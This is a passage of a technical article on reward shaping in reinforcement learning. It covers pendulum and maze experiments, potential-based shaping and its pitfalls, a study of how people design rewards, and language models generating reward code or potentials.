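The 161.5-episode figure understates the advantage of shaping because it leaves out the run that never found the target in 300 episodes. The other four runs first found it after about 45, 70, 145 and 210 episodes, so luck made a large difference. The demonstration removed most of the effect of luck, which suggests that the unshaped cost was hard to learn from mainly because the agent had trouble finding the target. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were only two runs with a demonstration.

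Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller worried that the shaped cost might lead the agent to raise the pole partway as fast as possible, even if the full swing-up then took longer. The times in the table show no sign of this. The unshaped controllers balanced less precisely, probably because the target area was so large. Under the published formula, any pole within about 66 degrees of vertical was in the target area, and the agent gained nothing by bringing it closer.

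However, the shaped cost led almost every run into a "windmill" phase, in which the controller spun the pole faster and faster. A pole turning at a constant speed spends as much time above the pivot as below it, so its cost is about 0.005 per step, half that of a hanging pole. Every run with the standard settings got past this phase, but a much smaller neural network stayed in it for about 200 episodes.

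### Changing the cost during training

After 134 episodes of one run, the researchers gave the controller a wider choice of speeds and replaced the shaped cost with the unshaped one, hoping for a faster swing-up. The program could still learn from the stored data because it could recalculate the cost of every past step. In a separate test, they trained a controller for the opposite task, bringing a swinging pole to rest, using only stored episodes.

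The average swing-up time fell from 71 steps to 54 within two episodes, although the wider choice of speeds explains much of this. But balancing got steadily worse, because the controller no longer gained anything by holding the pole straighter inside the target area. After episode 143, the researchers restored the slope only inside the target area, and balancing began to recover.

They then shrank the target area in two steps, which by their formula took it from 66 degrees either side of vertical to about 26 and then 2.6. Skinner trained animals in a similar way, raising the requirement once they could meet the previous one. The controller's average error fell from 1.24 degrees at episode 134 to 0.60 by episode 280, when it swung the pole up in about 50 steps. The result demonstrates how engineers can adjust a reward during training. But the researchers also changed the learning rate and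 the discount factor, and they did only a single run, so the result can't show how much each change contributed.

### Comparing smooth and sparse scores

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) made it easy to compare the two kinds of reward in simulation. Its test tasks build rewards from a function called `tolerance`, which returns 1 when a measurement is inside a chosen interval. Outside the interval, the function returns 0 unless a margin is set, in which case its value declines smoothly as the measurement moves away.

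Suppose the interval is 5 degrees either side of upright and the reward falls in a straight line to zero over a margin of 30 degrees. A pole at 20 degrees then earns 0.5, and a pole beyond 35 degrees earns nothing. This would help an agent learning to balance the pole, but a hanging pole is 180 degrees from upright, so an agent learning to swing it up would need a much wider margin.

Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, even if the pole falls. The agent therefore can't gain by ending an episode early. Tassa and colleagues tested three algorithms on smooth and sparse versions of swinging up and of balancing from upright. These are the average scores after 100 million training steps:

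| Algorithm | Swing-up, smooth | Swing-up, sparse | Balance, smooth | Balance, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 558.4 | 179.8 | 951.6 | 857.4 |
| DDPG | 521.7 | 4.5 | 917.4 | 878.5 |
| D4PG | 845.5 | 808.4 | 966.9 | 1,000.0 |

DDPG learned almost nothing from the sparse swing-up reward, but D4PG, an extended version of DDPG in which 32 copies of the agent collect experience in parallel, did well. The gap was much smaller when the pole started upright, because the agent received the reward from the beginning. DDPG also did better when each run had 24 hours of training, scoring 855.6 with the smooth swing-up reward and 591.1 with the sparse one.

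The smooth and sparse scores measure different things, so the difference between them isn't simply the benefit of grading. A sparse score of 808.4 means the pole was in the target area for about 808 of the 1,000 steps. A smooth score also includes partial credit for the time the pole spent on its way up, so the same behaviour could produce both of D4PG's swing-up scores. In the balancing task, D4PG scored higher on the sparse version, probably because a slight lean inside the target area doesn't reduce the sparse reward. A fair comparison would train one agent on each reward and score both on the sparse reward.

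The best current methods score well on the sparse tasks with about a hundredth of the training. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) reports that, after one million steps, five methods scored 798 to 848 on sparse swing-up, 866 to 881 on smooth swing-up, and at least 967 on both versions of balancing.

Other methods are less reliable. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of eight methods averaged 847 on sparse swing-up after a million steps, but TD-MPC2, which plans ahead with a learned model, averaged 676, with a 95% confidence interval of 425 to 849. If eight of its ten runs had scored about 847 and two had scored zero, the average would have been about 678, so occasional failures to find the target may explain the low score. On smooth swing-up, TD-MPC2 scored 879, with a much narrower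 interval of 875 to 882.

With half a million steps, the gap between smooth and sparse swing-up scores again depends on the algorithm. *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports that the older method CURL scores 762.7 on smooth swing-up and 236.2 on sparse, while the paper's own method, EADream, scores 871.4 and 825.8.

Sparse rewards can also cause a program that plans by simulating its actions to fail. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026), a planner sampled sequences of actions over a limited time and received a reward only when the pole was within 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, of upright. It failed to swing the pole up with any of the sampling methods tested. If none of the sampled sequences reaches the target, they all score 0 and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. The planner did better with an added reward for *empowerment*, which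 is roughly how much its actions influence its future states. Rewarding empowerment alone produced a moderately high success rate, even though that reward contained no information about the pole's target position.

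## Why can an agent get stuck or learn no faster when the best behaviour is unchanged?

Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy the same, but a graded reward can still make that policy harder to find. The rewards may increase toward a dead end, or their size may be poorly matched to the agent's initial estimates.

### A goal behind a wall

Suppose an agent is inside a U-shaped wall and the goal is just outside the closed end. From the innermost cell, the goal is 2 units away in a straight line, but to reach it the agent has to back out until it is 6 units away and then walk around the wall. At the end of each episode, the agent receives 1 if it reached the goal and minus its distance from the goal otherwise, so reaching the goal is still the best outcome.

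An agent that walks up to the wall and stays there scores −2. If it starts the detour but runs out of time at the mouth of the U, it scores −6. A policy that tries the detour has to succeed more than about 57% of the time to beat staying at the wall. An untrained agent won't come close to that, so training discourages its attempts. Staying at the wall is a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves even though a quite different policy is better. With a success-only reward, the agent might also take a long time to find the goal, but any success rate above zero would beat staying at the wall.

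Exact potential-based shaping, with a potential of zero where the episode ends, doesn't create this problem for a policy-gradient method. It adds the same constant to every return from a given start, so it neither creates nor removes local optima. But, as in the four-move corridor, it also gives no guidance to an algorithm that weights actions by the return of the whole episode. In the wall example, the final distance guides the agent but also causes it to get stuck.

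Q-learning can get stuck even with exact shaping, because a fixed potential acts like a set of starting estimates. Suppose the potential is minus the distance, γ is 0.99, and the only task reward is at the goal. In the innermost cell, pushing forward and stepping back both start at −2. Pushing against the wall then gives an estimate of 0.99 × (−2) = −1.98, while stepping back gives 0.99 × (−3) = −2.97. Further pushes bring the first estimate closer to 0, so the agent leaves the wall only through random moves.

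The agent does escape the pocket if each step gives a reward of −1. After one try each, the estimates are −2.98 for pushing and −3.97 for stepping back. A second push lowers the estimate for pushing to −3.95 and a third lowers it to −4.91, so the agent steps back. It gradually learns that every cell in the pocket is worse than it first estimated, and works its way out. The same potential is too pessimistic for the first task and too optimistic for the second.

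### Driving away from the goal

In Mountain Car, a standard test problem from 1990, heading straight for the goal fails even though no walls block the way. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on the right, but its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly. It has to drive up the left-hand hill first and gain speed on the way down. The usual reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal.

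In the common version of the Mountain Car task, the bottom of the valley is at position −0.52 and the goal is at 0.5. A car that starts at rest at the bottom and always accelerates to the right gets to about −0.24 before it rolls back. A reward for being close to the goal is higher for this policy than for one that swings left but doesn't yet swing far enough to reach the goal. A better graded reward would be based on speed or energy, but a designer has to understand the solution to think of that.

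### Ignoring the distance

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested a search that does not use distance to the goal. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes with dead ends near the goal. In the ordinary version, networks whose robots finished closer to the goal were more likely to reproduce. In the other version, called *novelty search*, a network scored well if its robot finished far from where other robots had finished. The score was the average distance from the robot's finishing point to the nearest finishing points among the current population and an archive of earlier robots.

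| | Novelty | Distance to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average evaluations | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The hard maze required robots to pass through areas much further from the goal. In that maze, selecting networks by their robots' distance from the goal worked no better than selecting at random, even though each run could evaluate 250,000 networks.

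However, novelty search did well partly because the outer walls limited where robots could finish. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of these walls, robots could always find a new place to stop in the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the search based on distance. These experiments used evolution rather than reinforcement learning, so the success rates don't carry over directly, but the slope misleads either kind of search.

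### Using a second attempt to find the trap

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, kept the distance reward but made it less attractive to finish in a trap. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts with the same policy, start and goal. Each attempt then treats the other's final position as an "anti-goal". A successful attempt receives 1, and a failed one receives

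min(0, distance to the anti-goal − distance to the goal)

Suppose one attempt ends at the wall, 2 units from the goal. If the other attempt ends in the same place, it scores −2. If it ends near the mouth of the U instead, 6 units from the goal and 5 from the first attempt, it scores −1. The agent therefore scores higher for leaving the wall, even though it hasn't reached the goal. The algorithm leaves the closer attempt out of the policy update unless that attempt succeeded or the two attempts ended within a chosen distance ε of each other. As the agent learns to reach the goal, more of its attempts receive 1, so the reward turns into the success-only reward without a schedule.

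Trott and colleagues tested this in a maze with a moving point and in a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot, using five runs per method in each. With the plain distance reward, the policy-gradient algorithm PPO never reached the goal in either maze. With Sibling Rivalry, it reached the goal in all five runs in both. With a curiosity bonus, one run reached the goal in the first maze and two did in the second. With hindsight relabelling, one run reached it in the first maze and three did in the second.

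They also found a local optimum in a task that needs no detour. An agent moved around a 13 × 13 grid of unlit pixels and had to switch some on to match a picture. Its reward depended on the number of wrong pixels. If the picture has 10 lit pixels, for example, switching one on at random is a mistake 94% of the time. Agents with the plain reward learned to stop switching pixels and never made progress. In Minecraft, an agent meant to build a structure likewise stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry solved this in both tasks.

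The method needs complete episodes and control over where they start. In the longest U-shaped mazes, where almost every position was further from the goal than the trap was, it worked well only with a carefully chosen ε.

### When progress earns a penalty

Shaping can also mislead an agent even when the potential rises toward the target. If a designer adds a constant c to every potential except the zero at the end of an episode, the reward for each step before the last changes by (γ − 1)c. With c = 10 and γ = 0.99, this lowers the reward by 0.1 per step. The reward for the last step falls by 10, because the agent loses the whole constant at once. These reductions always have a discounted total of 10, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent receives them one step at a time.

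The same effect can turn progress into a penalty. If an agent moves from a potential of 50 to one of 50.4, its shaping reward is

0.99 × 50.4 − 50 = −0.104

The agent would lose 0.5 by staying where it is and 0.896 by moving back to 49.6, so the step forward is still the best of the three actions. An agent that has tried all three will learn this. But if its estimates start at 0 and it has tried only the step forward, it now prefers the two worse actions, whose estimates are still 0.

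For a positive potential Φ, the shaping reward is negative unless the potential rises by more than

Φ × (1 − γ)/γ

With a discount factor of 0.99, a step must raise the potential by more than about 0.505 to earn a positive shaping reward when the potential is 50, but by only about 0.051 when it is 5. Small advances are therefore penalised more as the agent approaches the goal. With negative potentials, such as minus the distance, small retreats can earn a positive reward. Moving from −50 to −50.4 earns 0.104, and this problem is worst far from the goal. Dividing all the potentials by 100 makes these rewards 100 times smaller but doesn't change their signs.

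The final step can be even more misleading. If the potential just before the goal is 50 and the goal reward is 10, reaching the goal gives 10 − 50 = −40. The agent has to learn that this penalty only offsets potential it received earlier.

### Matching the potential to the starting estimates

In one test in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Müller and Kudenko used a Q-learning agent that had to cross a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the goal. Their potential was the optimal value function, the ideal choice in theory. The agent converged quickly when its estimates started at 0, but it still hadn't converged after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

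They recommend shifting the potential so that a step with no progress looks about as good as an untried action. The shift should add

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

to each step before the last, where Q₀ is the starting estimate and r is the usual task reward per step. To do this, the designer adds b/(γ − 1) to every potential except the final zero. Müller and Kudenko also used potentials that grow exponentially, so that whether progress earns a positive reward depends on the percentage increase and not on the current level. At γ = 0.99, any increase of more than about 1% does.

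In another grid test, with γ = 0.95 and a reward only at the goal, agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift in potentials matched their starting estimates. With a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift lowered the potentials by about 20. Agents then received a reward of roughly 20 wherever an episode ended, even if it ended because time ran out. Some agents learned the route very quickly, but others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

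The shift also mattered for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In CartPole, shaping with a potential based on the pole's angle made agents learn faster when b was zero or negative, but they consistently performed very badly when b was positive.

A likely reason is that b = 1 lowers every potential by 100 at γ = 0.99, so the agent gets an immediate reward of about 100 for dropping the pole. An agent that balances the pole forever gets the same discounted total, spread out as a reward of 1 per step. But a network that hasn't learned to predict those later rewards will estimate that dropping the pole is better.

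In Mountain Car, where the potential was the car's speed, agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 worked best. The formula also gives b = 1 for a reward of −1 per step and estimates near 0. The large shaping reward for ending an episode may also have helped, because it encourages the agent to reach the goal in Mountain Car, whereas it encourages failure in CartPole. A designer therefore can't choose the shift from the potential alone.

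### A running humanoid robot

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid with ten controlled leg joints. The main reward was for running and turning at the commanded speeds. The shaping favoured an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs. One version gave the robot these extra rewards directly at every step, while the other used the same quantities as potentials, so the robot was rewarded for improving them.

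Over ten runs each, potential-based shaping, direct shaping and no shaping reached similar performance. Potential-based shaping was only slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher return. But its results varied much less between runs, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 without shaping.

Potential-based shaping was also much less sensitive to the choice of weights when Jeon and colleagues varied each one from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With large direct rewards, the robot concentrated on the shaping terms and ran less well. A strong reward for staying upright did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the directly shaped robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the target, while the robot with potential-based shaping ran at 0.639.

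To get these results, they had to set γ to 1 in the shaping formula while keeping it at 0.99 for the rest of the training. The exact formula made learning unstable, which they link to the problem of misleading sizes and signs. Under the exact formula, a robot that holds a perfect posture receives a small penalty at every step, while under the modified one it receives none. The modified formula no longer strictly guarantees that the best policy stays the same. Potential-based shaping was useful for this robot mainly because it was easier to tune, and only in this modified form, which the theorem doesn't fully cover.

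### Two potentials for the same safety rule

A more recent experiment shows how much the choice of potential can matter. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, trained agents to earn rewards without breaking a safety rule tracked by a 22-state automaton. Their method trains a backup policy to avoid violations and lets it take over when the main policy proposes a risky action. In one gridworld, they shaped the safety cost with two different potentials. The first, computed automatically, added a penalty for moving closer to a violation. The second was based on the number of steps needed to return the automaton to its starting state.

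The first potential made learning slightly unstable, and the agent settled on a policy that wasn't the best. The second improved stability, and the agent reached the best policy. The difference was larger for another algorithm, which subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward. With the first potential, its agent settled on the safest possible policy and earned no reward, while the second improved safety and reward.

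Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the collapse to the difficulty of balancing reward against a penalty, since even small changes in the cost can upset the balance. The theorem requires bounded potentials, but they define the second potential as infinite at a violation, so the experiment isn't a clean test of the theorem. It also covers only one environment. Still, designers who rely on the guarantee should check that training with the potential works at least as well as training without it.

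### Changing the reward during training

To avoid these problems, a designer might fade out the shaping reward so that the agent finishes training on the task reward alone. This removes any lasting incentive to collect the shaping reward, but it doesn't free an agent that is already stuck. In the wall example, an agent that always stays at the wall would receive 0 in every episode once the distance reward was gone, so it would have nothing to learn from.

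Removing a potential can even make an agent worse at first. In the corridor with γ = 0.99 and minus the distance as the potential, a fully trained Q-learning agent has shaped estimates of 11.90 for going right from cell 2 and 11.70 for going left. If the shaping suddenly stops, the next update for each action gives:

- right: 0.99 × 11.00 = 10.89
- left: 0.99 × 12.80 = 12.67

The agent now prefers to go left because its old estimates are higher in cells further from the goal. It will recover, but only after relearning the values. Adding each state's potential to its estimates at the switch would prevent this in a small table, but this is harder to do exactly in a neural network.

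Switching the shaping on has the opposite effect. If the agent has already learned the unshaped values, the first updates give 10.91 for right and 8.73 for left, which temporarily exaggerates the advantage of the correct move.

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, compared the two orders. They took the idea from toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals. Their agents started with a success-only reward and later received potential-based shaping for getting closer to the goal, or the other way round. The switch came after about one, two or three twelfths of the training. These are some of the average scores, with the three switching times in order:

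| Task | Sparse, then dense | Dense throughout | Sparse throughout | Dense, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching a target | 65.5, 65.7, 94.2 | 64.2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| CartPole with a target position | 3.2, 14.6, 5.3 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 1.6, 0.4, 1.0 |
| Lunar lander | 138.7, 63.4, 168.9 | 139.7 | 142.5 | 140.8, 130.6, 142.4 |
| Playroom maze | 23.0, 21.9, 25.8 | 18.9 | 17.5 | 16.1, 17.2, 17.6 |

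The robot arm is the clearest evidence against removing the shaping early. It learned the task with shaping throughout, but scored 0 whenever the shaping stopped. The corridor calculation may explain part of this. The training program also stored each reward with the step that earned it, so after a switch the agent learned from both old and new rewards.

The evidence for starting with a sparse reward is weaker. The best of the three switching times beat every alternative in all four tasks, but a designer wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. On the robot arm, two of the three switching times did no better than shaping throughout. On the lunar lander, the middle switching time had the worst average of all, with a standard deviation of 160.6, so some of its runs must have gone very badly.

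Park and colleagues suggest that the late switch smooths the loss landscape and leads the network to a flatter minimum, where small changes to its parameters affect the loss less. Their measurements only partly support this. The best lunar lander agents had the flattest minima, but on the robot arm, agents that had learned nothing had the flattest. A simpler possible explanation is that an agent without hints tries more varied actions, and this experience becomes useful when the hints arrive.

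## How are graded rewards designed, and how often do designers get them wrong?

Designers usually write a graded reward as a weighted sum of terms, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and adjust the weights. They often get it wrong. In one controlled study, 16 of 30 people with training in reinforcement learning submitted a reward that failed to encode a simple grid task. Language models now write rewards too, and make some of the same mistakes.

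### A weighted sum and repeated adjustment

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, include a typical example from a 2019 paper on simulated driving. At each step, the car earns (v − 40)/40, where v is its speed, between 40 and 80 km/h. It also gains 0.5 for overtaking and loses 0.25 for changing lanes and 10 for a collision.

With these weights, ten steps at top speed make up for a crash, and changing lanes to overtake and then changing back earns no reward beyond that for the extra speed. Such consequences are hard to see in a list of weights, so designers tend to look for them in a trained agent's behaviour.

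Designers almost always tune graded rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

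A designer can catch blatant failures, such as a car that drives in circles, by watching the trained agent. Knox and colleagues suggest this is why they found no such failures in the driving papers. But the designer sees only what one algorithm learns in one training run, and the same reward may work badly with a different algorithm or a longer run.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should avoid being hungry for as many of them as possible. It is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and then has to go back to the water.

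A reward in this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best found for Q-learning at γ = 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best found for Q-learning at γ = 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Participant P23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Participant P25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |

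Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by people. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, agents trained with an algorithm called DDQN went about 139,000 of a possible million steps without hunger in 30 repeat runs, while agents trained with another algorithm, A2C, managed about 15,000.

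Some of the disagreement between rankings may be noise, since rewards with similar results can easily swap places from one set of ten runs to the next. Changing γ can also change which policy is best for a shaped reward, as it did in the corridor, so comparisons across values of γ don't isolate the effect on learning. But the repeat runs confirm that a reward can work well with one algorithm and badly with another. A researcher who tunes a reward with one algorithm and then uses it to compare several may therefore favour that algorithm without noticing.

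### What 30 designers did

For the second part of the study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four US research universities: a postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, and had to train at least three agents. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

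The researchers then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well at the task as the best policy for the task's own reward. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. Only 14 of those also passed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

P23's reward shows how a design can pass one test and fail the other. It gives 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, so an agent can stay at the water and earn about 0.45 per step, allowing for occasional thirst. By a rough calculation, travelling between food and water earns about 0.62 per step when they are 3 steps apart, but only about 0.39 when they are 9 steps apart. At 9 steps, the agent therefore earns more by staying at the water and never eating.

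Most participants (83%) set the reward values by judging how good each state was. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. However, the best policy for the resulting reward is to drink forever, because the small rewards for staying at the water add up. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

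Nearly all participants (97%) added shaping, even though every available algorithm could learn from the task's own reward. They tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Half identified a specific problem at least once before changing a reward, but others guessed. One participant said of a value, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. This figure is less convincing than their finding of 16 invalid rewards. They counted a participant's reward as overfitted if a reward the participant had rejected did clearly better with any of three standard algorithms. The test didn't use the participant's own algorithm, so it can't distinguish a reward tuned to that algorithm from one that was a poor choice in general.

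The study covers one task, and most of the designers were students working under time pressure. Professionals with more time might do better, but they also work on harder tasks, where nobody can check the reward by computing the best policy.

### Comparing a crash with a parked car

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for designers to run on a reward. Four can reveal definite faults: shaping with no safety guarantee, rankings that people would reject, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that agents learn to exploit. The other four can reveal warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

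Knox thinks the most useful check is to compare people's ranking of whole trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) with the ranking given by the reward. The designer can do this without training an agent, by picking two trajectories that everyone would rank the same way, adding up the rewards for each and checking whether the better one has the higher return.

Suppose a car earns 1 for each kilometre of progress on an 8-kilometre trip and loses 1 for a crash. If it crashes halfway, it earns 4 − 1 = 3, compared with 0 if it stays parked. The reward therefore favours the crash, even though anyone would rather leave the car parked.

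A crash penalty of 10 puts the outcomes in the right order, because a crash now earns −6. But a completed trip earns 8, so a car that crashed on 57% of its trips would average the same reward as one that stayed parked. Knox and colleagues call this crash rate the *indifference point*. To make driving worthwhile only when the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 1,000, the designer needs a penalty of about 8,000.

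Nine of the driving papers gave enough detail for these calculations. In seven, a drive that ended in a crash halfway had a higher return than staying parked, though one of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The other two rewards ranked these outcomes correctly, but driving still had a higher return than staying parked at far too high a crash rate. Even under the stricter one, this would be true for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US, whose crash rate Knox and colleagues roughly estimated.

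A very large penalty for crashing can create the opposite problem, because an untrained car that crashes constantly will learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. The proper value defines the task, and the temporary reduction is a form of shaping.

At least 13 of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed used shaping to reward driving habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lane. These habits usually help, but a penalty for changing lane also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the 13 papers, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

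### Turning the check into a score

A single bad comparison reveals a fault but doesn't tell the designer whether the next version is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, therefore turned the check into a score. When there are no ties, it is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

so 1 means full agreement with a person's ranking and −1 means complete disagreement.

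In their example, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, for an average return of 4. The reward therefore ranks this gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score in tasks that never end, as long as the options in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

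Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores.

Designing a reward from scratch is harder. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a lunar lander. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score, and 20% otherwise. With only five or six designers in each group, the size of this gap is very uncertain. The score also saved little work, since designers adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

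### Reward code from language models

Language models can do much of this work because a reward is usually a short piece of code. Two systems published in 2024 established the approach. Eureka had a language model write hundreds of candidate rewards and kept improving those that trained the best agents in simulation. Text2Reward generated dense reward code from a description of the task and its environment. Neither system restricts the code to potential-based rewards, so the invariance theorem doesn't apply to the rewards they produce.

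In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied why rewards written by language models can fail. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for small grid tasks, such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. In the basic version of the experiment, the model wrote one reward, and the researchers used PPO to train an agent on it for 3,000 episodes.

The most damaging mistake was *reward flooding*. One reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps were worth as much as the maximum reward for the task itself. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. In other cases, the model got details of the environment wrong, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

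Wang and colleagues then added a repair loop. After a trial run of 500 episodes, a program checked the results for simple warning signs. A high average reward with a success rate below 20% suggested that the agent was collecting shaping rewards without finishing the task. A low reward with a success rate below 10% suggested that the shaping was too weak. The language model used this diagnosis and its old code to revise the reward, up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

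| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With repair | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Repair helped greatly on the first two tasks. On the last two, agents did best without shaping, and even rewards written by people lowered their performance.

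The diagnosis seems to explain only part of the gain. On KeyCorridor, agents succeeded 11.5% of the time when the model received only the trial run's numbers and a request to improve the reward. The success rate rose to 70.7% when the prompt also listed common mistakes, and to 86.7% when it also included the diagnosis, though this last difference could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues ran a stricter comparison in which the first attempt also had the list of mistakes and a full description of the environment. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences between one attempt and repair was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Using the same four model calls and the same amount of training on a population of candidate rewards was also competitive with repair. Much of the benefit of repair may therefore come from better instructions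 and more than one try.

More tries matter because the quality of the generated code varies so much. On DoorKey 8×8, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across different generated rewards, but only 0.3 points across training runs. Wang and colleagues state that these rewards are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

### Potentials from language models

A designer can restore the guarantee by having the model estimate a potential instead of writing the reward. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose this for an agent that follows a list of subgoals. A language model reads a description of the state and scores the agent's progress toward the current subgoal g from 0 to 1. The potential is a multiple of that score, and the shaping reward is

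F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Hounwanou and colleagues argue that wrong scores can then slow learning but can't change the best policy. This holds while the subgoal stays the same, but it can fail when the subgoal changes, because the formula uses the old subgoal in both terms. Suppose the agent picks up a key, which completes a subgoal and earns it credit for a potential of 1. Its potential for the next subgoal, opening a door, is 0.2, so the next step subtracts only 0.2 and the agent keeps the other 0.8 as an ordinary bonus. The first term has to use the new subgoal for the potentials to cancel.

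They checked the result on a task with three states, using four sets of potentials, and the best policy never changed. However, one of their reported values shows that the final state kept its potential instead of having it set to zero. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 everywhere, they report that the value of the start falls from 0.9 to 0.71. This equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, and the 0.81 would be absent if the final potential were zero. In the same task, a constant potential of −3 would change the best policy, because staying put forever would be worth 2 and finishing only 1.47. Scores between 0 and 1 can't cause this particular failure, but they claim the result for any bounded potential.

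Hounwanou and colleagues tested a language model's plans for 20 grid tasks. On average, the plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals that people had listed and included 5.3 unnecessary subgoals. The experiments don't show whether the method speeds up learning, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

### Potentials from images

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learn a potential from pictures. A small vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, sees two images from the agent's experience and a description of the goal. It decides which image is closer to the goal. A neural network then learns a score r for each image so that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

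e^r(i) / (e^r(i) + e^r(j))

The potential is 0.9/(1 + e^−r), which lies between 0 and 0.9, except that it is zero where an episode ends. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the last step still gives at least 0.1 after the potential drops to zero. With a large potential, that drop can exceed the goal reward and penalize the agent for succeeding.

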